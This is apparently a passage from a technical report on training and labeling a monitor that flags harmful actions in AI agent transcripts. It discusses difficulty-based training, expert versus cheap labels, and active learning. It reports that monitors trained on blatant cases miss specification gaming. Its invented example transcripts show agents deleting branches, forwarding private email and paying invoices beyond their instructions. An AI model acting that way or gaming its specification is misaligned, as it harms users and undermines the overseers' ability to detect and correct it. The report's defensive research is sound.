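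A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 88% if its ability is 2 units above the difficulty and 12% if it is 2 units below. Software then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded answers, so a question that only strong models get right receives a high difficulty. When every model has answered every question, this version of the method ranks the questions in the same order as the share of models that got each one wrong, so a developer can rank them by that share without special software.

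The answers came from a public leaderboard and covered 4,354 to 5,870 models for each of six datasets. Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest, fine-tuned a model on one bin at a time, and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this for seven models from two families.

Gains were largest in bins close to the training bin and shrank with distance in both directions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, a model trained on the easiest bin improved on neighboring bins but did badly from about the middle of the range upward. Training on the hardest bins of reasoning puzzles made the model worse at easy puzzles than it had been before training. Grade-school science showed almost no gain in any bin. On arithmetic word problems, one family of models improved across much of the range, while the other hardly improved.

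Individual results are noisy on the smaller datasets. The smallest has 756 questions, or about 76 per bin, so one answer changes the measured accuracy for a bin by more than a percentage point. The overall pattern is more trustworthy because it recurred across models and datasets.

### How far the two studies conflict

Hase and colleagues compare easy training with hard training, whereas Kordi and colleagues compare each trained model with the same model before training. Both studies include the same collection of grade-school science questions. On those questions, Hase and colleagues found that easy examples recovered nearly the whole supervision gap, and Kordi and colleagues found almost no improvement from training on any difficulty bin. These findings can both be true, because easy training can be as good as hard training even when neither improves the model much. Kordi and colleagues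 also left out the results for training and testing on the same bin, so nobody can calculate the supervision gap recovered from their published comparison.

The models and training methods also differ. Llama 2 70B was a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, so a few examples could show it what to do. Kordi and colleagues used models that already followed instructions, which left less to gain from training. They also adjusted all of the models' parameters over five passes through a narrow set of questions, which made damage to existing abilities more likely.

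The most important difference for a monitor is probably what "difficulty" means. Human and model difficulty are only weakly related, so a set of questions that people find easy contains many that models find hard. Training on it is closer to training on a range than "easy" suggests. Each of Kordi and colleagues' bins, by contrast, confines the model to one level of difficulty.

Evidence from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) fits this explanation. Burns and colleagues trained language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on text classification tasks with two possible answers, so their results bear directly on classifiers. In one test, an example counted as harder if only larger models got it right consistently. With the number of examples fixed and every label correct, accuracy generally rose as harder examples were allowed into the training set, but small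 models got worse when the examples were too hard for them. In another test, GPT-4 stood in for human opinion by judging which of two examples was easier. Models trained on only the 30% or 50% of examples ranked easiest did very well on hard ones. Burns and colleagues caution that the ranking may be noisy, and a noisy ranking would leave many hard examples in the easy set.

The chess experiment by Burns and colleagues shows that training on examples people find easy is not always enough. They fine-tuned models on puzzles rated no higher than a cutoff between 800 and 1,300, then tested them on puzzles rated 2,000 and above. The ratings were based on players' successes and failures on a puzzle website. Training raised average accuracy and often helped on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or more. On the hardest puzzles, the models did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. Choosing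 a chess move differs from classifying a transcript, but Kordi and colleagues found the same pattern.

In all the studies, training helps less as the difficulty gap widens, but the results differ on how soon this happens and whether training can do harm. If cheap labels come from transcripts that are easy for people, the company should check how many of those transcripts are also easy for models before relying on the labels.

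### Judging an answer and producing one

Most of this evidence comes from models that answer questions, while a monitor only judges what another model did, and judging may generalize better from easy cases to hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using competition mathematics problems sorted into five difficulty levels. They trained reward models, which score solutions, on the three easier levels. For each test problem, they had a model write many solutions and chose the answer by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The weighted vote beat an ordinary majority vote, by a larger margin on the two harder levels.

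The same approach worked for code. A reward model trained only on introductory programming problems picked the best of 16 programs for each harder problem. With the larger of two models, this raised the share of interview-level problems fully solved from 3.3% for a single program to 10.7%. On competition-level problems, the share rose from 0% to 3%, or three problems out of 100.

These results are encouraging for monitors, but picking the best of several solutions is easier than monitoring. The reward model only has to rank solutions to the same problem, so it doesn't matter if it scores every solution to a hard problem too low. A monitor compares every transcript's score with the same threshold. If it gives harmful actions lower scores in complicated transcripts, it will miss them, even if it ranks them above harmless actions in equally complicated transcripts.

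In a more direct test of verdicts, scores fell steeply as the problems got harder. The test, *ProcessBench*, is a benchmark of mathematical solutions at four levels of difficulty, in which human experts marked the mistakes. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports that one reward model scored 70.8 on grade-school problems, 53.6 on competition problems, and 22.9 and 21.0 on two olympiad-level sets. The paper's own reward model, trained only on the competition problems, beat another of similar size on both olympiad sets. Its training carried over to some extent, but a model can outscore one that does badly and still give unreliable verdicts.

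*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) provides the closest evidence for activation probes. Its models give correct answers when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and unreliable ones when "Bob" does. Probes trained to detect the truth on only the easy Alice questions did slightly worse on the hard ones than probes whose training was not limited to easy questions. They also recovered much of the truth on hard questions in Bob's prompts, where the model's own answer was wrong. This is encouraging for a company that can label only simple cases, but these probes detect whether an answer is correct, and the activations may not represent whether an action is unauthorized as clearly.

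### The case for the hardest examples

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) recommend the opposite of Hase and colleagues. They assumed a budget that covers 10% of the available problems and compared four ways to choose that 10%. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the untrained model failed it. The table shows the gain in accuracy on grade-school word problems, in percentage points.

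| Problems used for training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest tenth | 3.5 | 8.3 | 14.9 |
| Middle tenth | 26.7 | 24.3 | 28.5 |
| Random tenth | 29.5 | 34.9 | 36.2 |
| Hardest tenth | 34.2 | 39.4 | 37.3 |

Training on the hardest problems gave the best results every time, but a random choice came within five points. On a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, even the easiest tenth gave a gain of 36.5 points, compared with 40.3 for the hardest. Pikus and colleagues also report that only training on the hardest problems improved results on a much harder mathematics contest. That improvement, from 33% to 40% on 15 questions, amounts to one more question solved.

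Their explanation depends on the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts each problem several times and learns from the difference between its successes and failures. If every attempt succeeds, it learns nothing from that problem. For Qwen3-4B, 34% of training steps on the hardest problems had mixed results, compared with 4% on the easiest.

A classifier doesn't have this problem, because it learns something from every label, though more from some than others. In the usual training method for a probe, the adjustment from one example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. A case the probe already gets right with 99% confidence therefore counts a fiftieth as much as one where p is 50%. This is a reason to label fewer blatant cases once the monitor recognizes them.

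The same formula makes wrong labels dangerous. If the probe is 99% confident and the label wrongly contradicts it, the adjustment is almost as large as it can be. Wrong labels are also more common among cases that appear hard. Suppose 5% of 1,000 labels are wrong and a monitor gives the true verdict 90% of the time, whether or not the label is right. It will disagree with 140 labels: 95 because the monitor is wrong and 45 because the label is wrong. Training only on these "hard" examples raises the share of wrong labels from 5% to 32%.

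*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), which also trained models to solve problems, shows that the better choice of training problems depends on the quality of the verdicts. When fixed rules checked the answers, training on problems with easily checked answers gave a score of 39.6, compared with 35.7 for problems with hard-to-check answers. The paper attributes this to more accurate rewards on the easily checked problems. When a language model judged the answers instead, training on the hard-to-check problems gave the higher score, 43.4 compared with 41.2.

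Classifiers can benefit from training on both easy and hard examples. *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training* (2019) found that hard images contributed more than easy ones to an image classifier's performance on new images, but that removing a large number of easy images hurt performance badly. Easy images also tended to look more alike than hard ones, so a few easy examples of each kind may help almost as much as a large number.

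Checkervarty tested whether hard examples improve activation probes by having language models write conversations meant to fool the current probe and a judge model check them. After ten rounds, average AUROC had risen by up to 0.12 for instruction-following and 0.05 for high-stakes situations, and by less than 0.01 for harmful replies. None of the resulting probes beat the best probe trained on ordinary synthetic examples for the same concept. Looking for a probe's mistakes helps when the starting data is weak, but here it didn't replace a good description of the cases the monitor has to cover.

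### Subtle misbehavior is often a different kind

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a monitor can learn to catch subtle misbehavior from obvious examples. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on violations of safety rules in code. Its miss rate on such violations fell from 59% to zero, and it flagged only 3% of harmless code. But its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose to 86%.

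A bigger and more varied training set did not fix this. Yang and colleagues assembled 153,581 examples, concentrating on misbehavior that is fairly easy to construct. After training on all of them, the monitor missed 70% of specification gaming, up from 49% before training. The same happened with a larger model.

Some of the increase may come from the monitor flagging less overall, since training on the full set also reduced false alarms. A lower threshold might then recover some of the missed cases, but it would also raise false alarms. When Yang and colleagues trained the model on sycophancy and bias instead, it missed little in almost every category but flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless examples.

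The test also changed the kind of misbehavior, not just its subtlety. Code with a security hole differs from code written to trick an automatic test, and learning to spot one may not help a monitor much in spotting the other. Subtle misbehavior belongs on a developer's list of kinds to label separately, because a monitor trained on blatant cases may not recognize it.

### The order of training

Curriculum learning means training on easy examples first and harder ones later. Choosing the order is a separate decision from choosing which labels to buy, because the developer has already paid for all the examples and needs only more computation to try a different order. *Curriculum Learning*, a 2009 paper by Bengio, Louradour, Collobert and Weston, popularized the idea in machine learning. In one of the paper's experiments, a network learned to classify shapes better when it saw circles, squares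 and equilateral triangles before the more varied ellipses, rectangles and triangles.

Later tests were less favorable to starting with easy examples. In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021), Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur compared thousands of orderings on standard image datasets. They tried easy examples first, hard examples first, and a random order in which the training set grew at the same rate. The random order did at least as well as the others, so any small benefit they saw came from starting with fewer examples, not easier ones. Putting easy examples first did help when training time was short or when many labels were wrong.

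Hase and colleagues suggest that language models may not need elaborate curricula, since pretrained models already generalize well from easy examples. They did not test this directly, because their experiments varied which examples the model saw but not the order. Kordi and colleagues also trained on one bin at a time, and leave open whether a curriculum based on model difficulty would improve results across the range.

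The order of training examples matters little for the company's probe. A simple linear probe with standard regularization has a single best solution for a given set of labels, and training to completion reaches it whatever the order. If the company fine-tunes a language model, it can compare an easy-first order with a random one on the same labels.

### A rule for the company

Within each kind of transcript, the company should label cases that range from easy to hard, as measured by how models perform on them. It can have ten inexpensive language models judge every candidate transcript using its written policy. For staged and synthetic transcripts, it already knows the intended verdict and can count how many models got it wrong. For real transcripts, it has only the models' verdicts until an expert labels them. Disagreement among the models suggests a difficult case, but all ten can agree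 on the wrong verdict, so the company should count the errors once the expert labels arrive.

Three bands are enough for so few labels: clear cases, which at least nine of the ten models get right; mixed cases, which five to eight get right; and hard cases, which most get wrong. The company would take six or seven of each kind's first 20 labels from each band and include both harmful and harmless transcripts in every band. Without harmless transcripts among the hard cases, the monitor could learn to flag anything complicated.

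Before paying for more hard cases, the company should have a second expert relabel some of those it already has. If the two experts often disagree, the written policy probably needs fixing before more labels will help. Where they agree, the company should use most of the 150 labels in the second order on mixed and hard cases, since the monitor will need few more examples of what it already recognizes. If the company wants the monitor to catch concealed misbehavior, it should list that category separately and stage examples of it.

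The company has to report results by band to see whether this is working. The next table uses invented accuracies to show how an average can hide differences between bands. Clear cases make up 60% of the test, mixed cases 30% and hard cases 10%.

| Band | Before training | Trained on clear cases only | Trained on a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 96% | 90% |
| Mixed | 70% | 74% | 78% |
| Hard | 60% | 48% | 66% |
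| All cases | 75.0% | 84.6% | 84.0% |

The monitor trained on clear cases has slightly higher average accuracy than the other, but it does worse on hard cases than it did before any training, which is the warning sign to look for. The comparison needs the untrained score in every band, because 48% on its own could mean only that the cases are difficult. It should also show recall and the false positive rate separately, because a monitor can seem to improve on harmful cases just by flagging more of everything.

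The difficulty bands must come from models other than the monitor under test. If "hard" meant the cases that monitor gets wrong, its accuracy on them would be zero by definition. The bands must also be broad. With 200 test labels spread evenly over three bands, each band has about 33 harmful transcripts, and a true recall of 60% could measure anywhere from 43% to 77%. Splitting the bands further by kind would leave five or six harmful transcripts in each group, too few to learn anything from.

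A drop of 12 points could therefore be chance, though comparing both versions of the monitor on the same transcripts makes a real drop easier to detect. If accuracy on hard cases falls by much more than that, or falls again after the next batch, the company should stop buying clear cases and spend the remaining labels on the band where accuracy is falling. If that doesn't help, it can send a person the transcripts on which its ten models disagree.

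## Choosing between expert labels and cheap ones

In the company's plan so far, experts make all the human labels. The pilot and the first order use 150 expert labels, which leaves $15,000 of the training money for either 150 more or 1,500 labels from trained generalists. The better purchase depends on what experts actually charge and what kinds of mistakes generalists make.

### Pay, time and disagreement

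Academic projects pay little per label, because the items are short and students often do the work. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, undergraduates earned $5 an hour and doctoral students with teaching experience earned $15. The undergraduates took about six minutes to check a conversation, so at the same speed a doctoral student's verdict would cost $1.50. Legal experts for *KoBLEX* (2025), a set of Korean legal questions, earned about $75 for 80 items, or about 94 cents each.

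Companies that hire professionals to train AI models pay far more. Mercor, a large marketplace for such work, lists biology PhDs at $60 to $70 an hour. *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, a newsletter by gadallon, quotes listings of $200 for physicians and $90 to $150 for specialists in Git, the standard tool for managing versions of code. Customers pay more than these rates, because labelers receive 60% to 70% of Mercor's revenue, according to the investment research firm Sacra. A Git specialist would therefore cost the company roughly $130 to $250 an hour. At that rate, $100 would buy between 24 and 47 minutes, which makes it a plausible price for a careful reading of a long agent transcript.

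*When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) cites $25 an hour for generalist labelers from a professional vendor. With the same markup, $10 buys about 15 minutes of a generalist's time. The specialist therefore costs roughly four to six times as much per hour, and the cost per transcript reaches ten times the generalist's only if the specialist also spends two or three times as long on each one. The gap was smaller for *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots, where experts earned $15 an hour and undergraduates $7. The company should get quotes before it plans around a tenfold difference.

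Experts also disagree with each other. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), two researchers judging dangerous driving at first produced labels about as noisy as those of non-researchers. In a Google study of ad safety, a few hundred expert labels on confusing cases replaced about 100,000 crowd labels without making the model worse, according to a summary by joejoe1313 (2025), *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. The technology site KOCPC reports that this worked only when the experts' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, exceeded 0.8. If half the cases are dangerous, two people guessing at random would agree on about 50% of them, while two experts with a kappa of 0.8 would agree on 90%.

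### Three regimes

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured how best to divide a budget between good labels and weak ones. They used ordinary yes-or-no language tasks, such as judging whether a proposed answer to a reading question is correct. A good label counted as $1, and a weak label, which came from a language model with half a billion parameters, cost 10 cents. They trained Llama 3 8B on weak labels first and then on good labels for different examples.

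The table gives the most accurate of the many mixtures tried at each budget, averaged over three tasks. The label counts are approximate because they are calculated from the budget and the best share.

| Budget, in good labels | Accuracy | Share of labels that are weak | Weak labels | Good labels | Share of money spent on weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 70% | 100% | 650 | 0 | 100% |
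| 257 | 77% | 90% | 1,217 | 135 | 47% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% | 421 | 983 | 4% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0 | 4,097 | 0% |

With the smallest budget, the developer should buy only weak labels. Sixty-five good labels are too few for the model to learn the task, but 650 weak ones improve its performance even though many are wrong. Performance is still rising at 650 weak labels, so the next dollar should also go to weak labels.

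With a budget of 257, about 1,200 weak labels bring the model close to the best it can do with weak labels alone. More of them would add little, so the rest of the money is better spent on 135 good labels, which correct some of what the model has learned wrongly. Once the developer can afford a thousand or more good labels, those train the model almost fully, and weak labels add very little. With a budget of 1,025, weak labels still make up 30% of the best mixture but only 4% of the spending.

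The results depend on the price gap between weak and good labels. When a weak label cost half as much as a good one, the best mixture at a budget of 257 reached only 63%. A variant that put two solved examples in the prompt did best at that budget when it used no weak labels. It averaged 73%, but the result varied by about 10 points between runs.

Larger models seem to need fewer good labels. On the MMLU exam, neither 256 nor 1,024 good labels reliably brought out Llama 3 8B's knowledge, but either amount brought out most of the 70B version's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's training service allowed. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence because OpenAI's service may differ from their own training setup in ways they could not see.

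### The 90% rule applied to $30,000

The company's $30,000 training budget would buy 300 expert labels, which is close to the 257 row. If nine in ten labels are weak ones from generalists, ten labels cost $190, so the budget buys about 1,420 generalist labels and 158 expert ones. The company already has 150 expert labels, so it would spend nearly all of its remaining $15,000 on generalist labels.

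That is only a starting point, because the number of expert labels depends heavily on how the share is rounded. A share of 85% would mean 191 expert labels, and 95% would mean 103. The models are also old, and if newer ones need fewer good labels, a budget of 300 may already be large enough that weak labels add nothing. This is even more likely for an activation probe, since some of Checkervarty's probes reached half of their attainable gain with about 20 examples.

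The weak labels in the experiment came from a small model trained on 8,000 correct labels, and the budgets leave out the cost of those 8,000. Human generalists will make different mistakes from the model's. The tasks also needed no specialist knowledge, and the benchmarks were not reliable enough to show which labels are best for a classifier that has to be right more than 99% of the time. A monitor that reads mostly harmless traffic may need that accuracy.

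### Random mistakes and shared ones

A model can learn a task from labels that are often wrong, and can even become more accurate than the labeler. Burns and colleagues named this weak-to-strong generalization. The usual explanation is that the stronger model learned most of what the task requires during pretraining, so the labels only have to identify the task, and the model does not copy every mistake in them.

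How much a wrong label hurts training depends on whether the mistake is random. Suppose half the transcripts are harmful and generalists get 20% wrong at random in both directions. Then 80% of the transcripts they mark as harmful are harmful, as are 20% of those they mark as harmless. The average difference between the two groups, which is roughly what a simple probe learns from, is 60% as large as with perfect labels, so measuring it equally well takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many labels. In general, n labels that are each wrong at random with probability η are as useful as (1 − 2η)²n perfect ones.

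On this arithmetic, ten generalist labels are worth 3.6 perfect expert labels and cost as much as one. Generalists are the better purchase as long as their error rate is below about 34%. By the same formula, it is better to label more training transcripts than to have several people vote on each one. If three generalists vote on one transcript and their mistakes are unrelated, their joint verdict is wrong 10% of the time and is worth 0.63 of a perfect label. Their labels on three different transcripts are worth 1.08 perfect labels in total. Repeated labels are more useful in test sets, and *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes how to trade the number of items against the number of raters per item.

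If all mistakes were random, the company should buy generalist labels at any budget. Mallen and Belrose found that good labels work better at large budgets, which suggests that their weak labeler's mistakes followed patterns and that the stronger model learned some of them.

*When is a better LLM worth paying for?* (2026) models each label as the truth plus a bias plus random noise. Collecting more labels averages out the noise but not the bias. For example, if generalists don't know that a certain command option deletes backups and mark every transcript containing it as harmless, a monitor trained on their labels will learn to let those transcripts through. Ten times as many of these labels would only make the monitor more confident in this error.

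Even a few shared mistakes can cancel the advantage of cheaper labels. In the simple model used earlier, with a_k at 20, $30,000 buys either 300 perfect labels or 3,000 generalist labels with 20% random mistakes. The monitor's error is 6.7% with the perfect labels and 1.9% with the generalist labels. If the generalists also share a mistake that affects 5% of transcripts, and the monitor learns it, the error with their labels rises to 6.9%, slightly higher than with the perfect labels.

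A monitor will not learn every mistake its labelers share. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies simple learners, such as a linear model on fixed activations, using squared error. It proves that the trained model inherits the part of a labeler's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, two groups of labelers have the same average error of 5, but the trained model has an error of 3 with one group and 6 with the other. A probe can easily reproduce a mistake about one command, but it cannot reproduce mistakes people made because they were tired, since nothing in the activations shows who was tired.

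Li and Cai also prove that unlabeled data cannot always show which labelers to trust. Comparing cheap labelers shows where they disagree but not where they all make the same mistake, so the developer needs some expert labels. The number depends on how many sources of cheap labels the developer is choosing among, not on how many activations the probe reads, so a small set can be enough.

### Labels from models

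Many developers will want to use language models as the cheap labelers because they cost even less than generalists. *When Models Lie, We Learn* reports spending about $535 on model labels that mark false statements in text, and estimates that a comparable human-labeled set had cost $3,000.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, tested cheap labels on a security classifier that matches descriptions of software vulnerabilities to the attack techniques they make possible. Analysts at MITRE, a US research organization, had labeled 1,207 vulnerabilities by hand. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy used a language model to label about 1,000 more. The model's labels matched the analysts' with an F1 of only 0.39, though Bonhomme and Dulaunoy say analysts often agree with each other no better on this task.

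| Training labels | Correct techniques found in the top five suggestions | F1 with rare techniques counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 243 expert | 55.6% | 0.114 |
| 972 expert | 67.3% | 0.177 |
| 972 expert and 984 model | 65.1% | 0.151 |

The classifier was still improving with more expert labels when the set reached 972. Adding the model's labels did not reliably improve the ranking, and it made the classifier worse on rare techniques, which had the fewest expert labels. This fits Mallen and Belrose's findings, since a developer with nearly a thousand expert labels already has enough that weak ones stop being useful. It also shows that weak labels may be least useful for the rare kinds of example where a developer most wants them.

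Keeping only the more reliable model labels can help a great deal. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a weak model's activations whether its answer was right, using labeled questions from a different benchmark. They then trained a stronger model on the answers the network rated most reliable. In one test, the weak model was right 43% of the time. The stronger model, which had 13 billion parameters, scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on unfiltered answers, 80.9% on filtered answers and 81.2% on true labels. The filter worked less well when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

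Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that filtering favors easy examples, which is a drawback for monitors. The correction for systematically biased labels in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) also favors easy examples, because it trains the stronger model a second time on only the examples where that model is most confident. A developer who filters should therefore have experts label some of the difficult cases that the filter removes.

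Routing methods send those cases to experts from the start. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025), a model labels the items it is sure about and experts label the rest, with the cutoff set to keep the overall share of wrong labels below a chosen limit. On a media bias task, this saved 14% of the expert labels with GPT-4o and 8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Choosing between the two models for each article saved 42%, with under 5% of the labels wrong. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a slower reasoning model between the fast model and the experts, and reports a 78.5% lower cost. These savings are for labeling a dataset to a given accuracy, and neither result shows how good a monitor trained on that dataset would be.

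If several models judge each item, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) recommends using a small set of expert labels to calibrate all the models, so that their scores match how often they are right. This usually worked better than using the labels to select only the most accurate models. For human labelers, *REALM* (2026) describes a way to estimate each person's reliability while training the classifier, so the company should record who made each label.

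Experts can also give cheaper kinds of answer. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) divides a budget between true labels and quick comparisons, in which a person says which of two models' answers is closer to the truth. It shows that some true labels are always necessary, and that comparisons are worth buying only if they are informative enough for their price. The method estimates averages and relationships in the data and does not train classifiers. It would suit ratings of harm severity better than yes-or-no verdicts, because a comparison reveals nothing when both models say "harmless".

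### When labelers copy the machine

The company could speed up its generalists by showing them a model's verdict to confirm or correct. Some would then accept the verdict without reading the transcript, much as Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The company would pay $10 each for labels the model could have produced for a few cents, and those labels would repeat the model's systematic mistakes.

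Paying labelers for accuracy does not reliably keep them checking a model's labels when the model is rarely wrong. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) assumes that the model is wrong with probability p and that a labeler who puts in effort e catches a share q(e) of its mistakes. The final label is then wrong with probability p(1 − q(e)). When p is small, a labeler who accepts every model label is right almost every time, so effort hardly changes the pay. Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule based only on accuracy, the payment needed to keep labelers making an effort grows without limit as p approaches zero. For simple rules, it grows at least as fast as 1/p.

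The proposed remedy is to plant mistakes. On a random fraction ρ of the tasks, the labeler sees a verdict that the company knows is wrong and earns a bonus b for correcting it. The reward for effort then depends on ρ and b, which the company controls, and no longer on how good the model is.

Suppose that catching a share e of the model's mistakes takes a labeler effort worth 5e² dollars per transcript, and the company wants e to be 0.8. The labeler will put in that effort only if catching a slightly larger share earns as much as the extra effort costs, which at 0.8 is $8 per unit of e. If the model is wrong 2% of the time and the company pays only for correct labels, it has to offer 8/0.02, or $400, per label. If the company instead plants mistakes in one transcript out of ten and pays a bonus for catching them, the bonus has to be 8/0.1, or $80. The labeler earns it on 8% of transcripts,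 so the average cost is $6.40 per label, which fits within the company's $10.

Yin and colleagues report that their full method, which also selects the items to label, cut costs by 70% to 80% on a survey and a protein dataset. But they simulated the labelers, and real people may spot the planted mistakes or respond differently to the bonus. The best planted mistakes are real model mistakes that a person corrected. The company already has some, because it ran ten inexpensive models on transcripts that experts later labeled. It could also hide the model's verdict, but labelers could still ask their own chatbot.

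### Where an expert's hour goes furthest

Writing the labeling guide probably comes first, because a good guide improves every cheap label that follows. In the driving project, labelers became more consistent after seeing worked examples that showed which future risks to count and when to give no verdict. This evidence is encouraging but informal, because the project did not compare groups with and without the examples. The company's guide should settle questions such as whether a user who says "clean this up" has authorized the agent to delete files.

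Settling disputes has better support, at least as a way to get accurate labels cheaply, since the routing methods save money by sending experts only the uncertain cases. Labelers can resolve some disputes themselves. For *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset in African languages, three native speakers labeled each language's examples. Where agreement was low, the organizers told them so and asked them to review their labels, without saying which ones were disputed. Agreement on whether a text was safe then became nearly perfect. But all three labelers can agree on a wrong label, and only an expert can find that mistake.

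Nobody seems to have tested whether experts are needed for harmless look-alikes. Kramár and colleagues used experts for theirs and had no set from generalists for comparison. Indirect evidence supports giving experts the kinds of examples that no one else can judge. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's experiment, expert labels improved results on rare techniques, while model labels made them worse.

### Spending the second $15,000

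The company should start with the guide and set aside $1,500 for it, the price of 15 expert labels. That buys roughly 6 to 12 hours of a specialist's time. Two generalists then study the guide and independently label the 120 transcripts from the first order, for $2,400. Experts have already labeled these transcripts, so the company can count the generalists' mistakes.

If a generalist mislabels 24 of the 120 transcripts, the true error rate is probably between 13% and 27%, well below the 34% at which random mistakes would cancel the price advantage. If two generalists each mislabel 24 and their mistakes are independent, they will both be wrong on about 5 transcripts. If both are wrong on 18, most of their mistakes are shared, and more generalist labels would teach the monitor to repeat them. Error rates for a single kind of transcript are much less certain, since 8 mistakes in 20 infrastructure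 transcripts could mean a true rate anywhere from 19% to 64%.

The company can also train the monitor twice on the same transcripts, once with each set of labels, and test both versions on held-out expert labels. This directly measures how the choice of labels affects the monitor. The company should repeat each run several times and ignore small differences. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's experiments, model labels appeared to do harm in the first run and to help in the next five, but a further repeat showed that the apparent gain was noise.

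Suppose generalists do well on four kinds but make many of the same mistakes on infrastructure and payments. Of the $11,100 left, the company could spend $6,000 on 600 generalist labels for the four kinds, including about 60 on planted mistakes. Another $4,000 would buy 20 more expert labels each for infrastructure and payments. The last $1,100 would pay an expert to settle 11 cases where a generalist contradicts most of the ten models. The total would be 201 expert labels, more than the 158 under the 90% rule.

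The company should fine-tune a language model on the generalist labels first and the expert labels second, as in Mallen and Belrose's experiment. The order of the labels doesn't affect a simple probe, so for a probe the company should weight them by reliability instead. If generalists are wrong 20% of the time at random, each of their labels should count about 0.6 as much as a perfect one, and less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

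## Letting the monitor choose which examples to label

The company now plans to buy 600 generalist labels and 40 more expert labels, and it must choose which transcripts to label. If one unlabeled transcript in 1,000 contains a harmful action, a random sample of 600 will more often than not include no harmful actions. The main alternative to random sampling is active learning, in which the partly trained monitor helps choose which transcripts people label next.

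### The loop

Nearly every version of active learning repeats the same steps:

1. People label a small first set.
2. The developer trains a monitor on all the labels so far.
3. The monitor scores every example in the pool.
4. A selection rule picks a batch of unlabeled examples.
5. People label the batch, and the developer returns to step 2 until the money runs out or the monitor stops improving.

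MIT's course notes *Growing or Compressing Datasets* describe an ideal case in which the error after n labels is about 2^(−n) with active learning and 1/n with random selection. Reaching 0.1% error then takes about 10 labels instead of 1,000. One example is finding a cutoff on a line, where each label in the middle of the uncertain stretch halves it.

Real data has no such simple boundary, and retraining a large model after every label is slow, so developers usually select examples in batches. A batch can be redundant, because the 100 examples with the best scores may be nearly identical. A probe is quick to retrain, so the company can keep its batches as small as its labelers' schedule allows.

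### Four rules that pick different transcripts

Uncertainty sampling picks the examples for which the monitor's estimated probability of danger, p, is closest to 0.5. Common versions of the rule pick by least confidence, smallest margin or highest entropy, but all three rank examples in the same order when there are only two possible verdicts.

Disagreement rules pick the examples on which several monitors' scores differ most. The monitors might, for instance, be trained on different random parts of the labeled set.

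Typicality rules pick examples that resemble many others in the pool, without using the verdicts. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, define an example's typicality as 1 divided by its average distance to its 20 nearest neighbors, measured in a pretrained model's internal representation. Since the most typical examples resemble each other, their method first sorts the pool into clusters, then takes the most typical example from each of the largest clusters that contain no labels yet.

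Discriminative selection trains a second classifier to tell labeled examples from unlabeled ones. It then picks the examples that this classifier scores as most likely to be unlabeled, which are the ones least like those already labeled.

Suppose the company has labeled some code and email transcripts but no payments, and its pool contains these four transcripts. The scores are invented.

| Transcript | Scores of three monitors | Average score | Typicality | Chance of being unlabeled, according to the second classifier |
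|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine code fix | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.03 | 5.0 | 0.30 |
| Deletes a branch after "clean this up" | 0.49, 0.52, 0.55 | 0.52 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Forwards a private email thread | 0.35, 0.75, 0.94 | 0.68 | 1.3 | 0.55 |
| Pays an invoice it was asked only to check | 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.97 |

Uncertainty sampling picks the deleted branch, disagreement picks the forwarded thread, typicality picks the routine fix, and discriminative selection picks the payment. All three monitors score the payment as harmless with high confidence because nothing in their training data resembles it, so a rule that relies on their scores would pick it last or nearly last. But discriminative selection would be just as likely to pick a harmless session that happened to be in Icelandic.

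### Rare cases and the first labeled set

At 1% prevalence, labeling 1,000 random examples yields about ten dangerous ones, and using a rule to select the examples can yield far more. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested eight selection rules on text at about this prevalence. On a collection of news articles, 219 of the 1,000 that uncertainty sampling picked were on the rare target topics.

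But selection can only find harmful transcripts that are already in the pool. If one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, a pool of 20,000 contains only about 20 harmful ones, and even a perfect selection rule would soon run out of them. The company needs a much larger pool, staged transcripts, or both.

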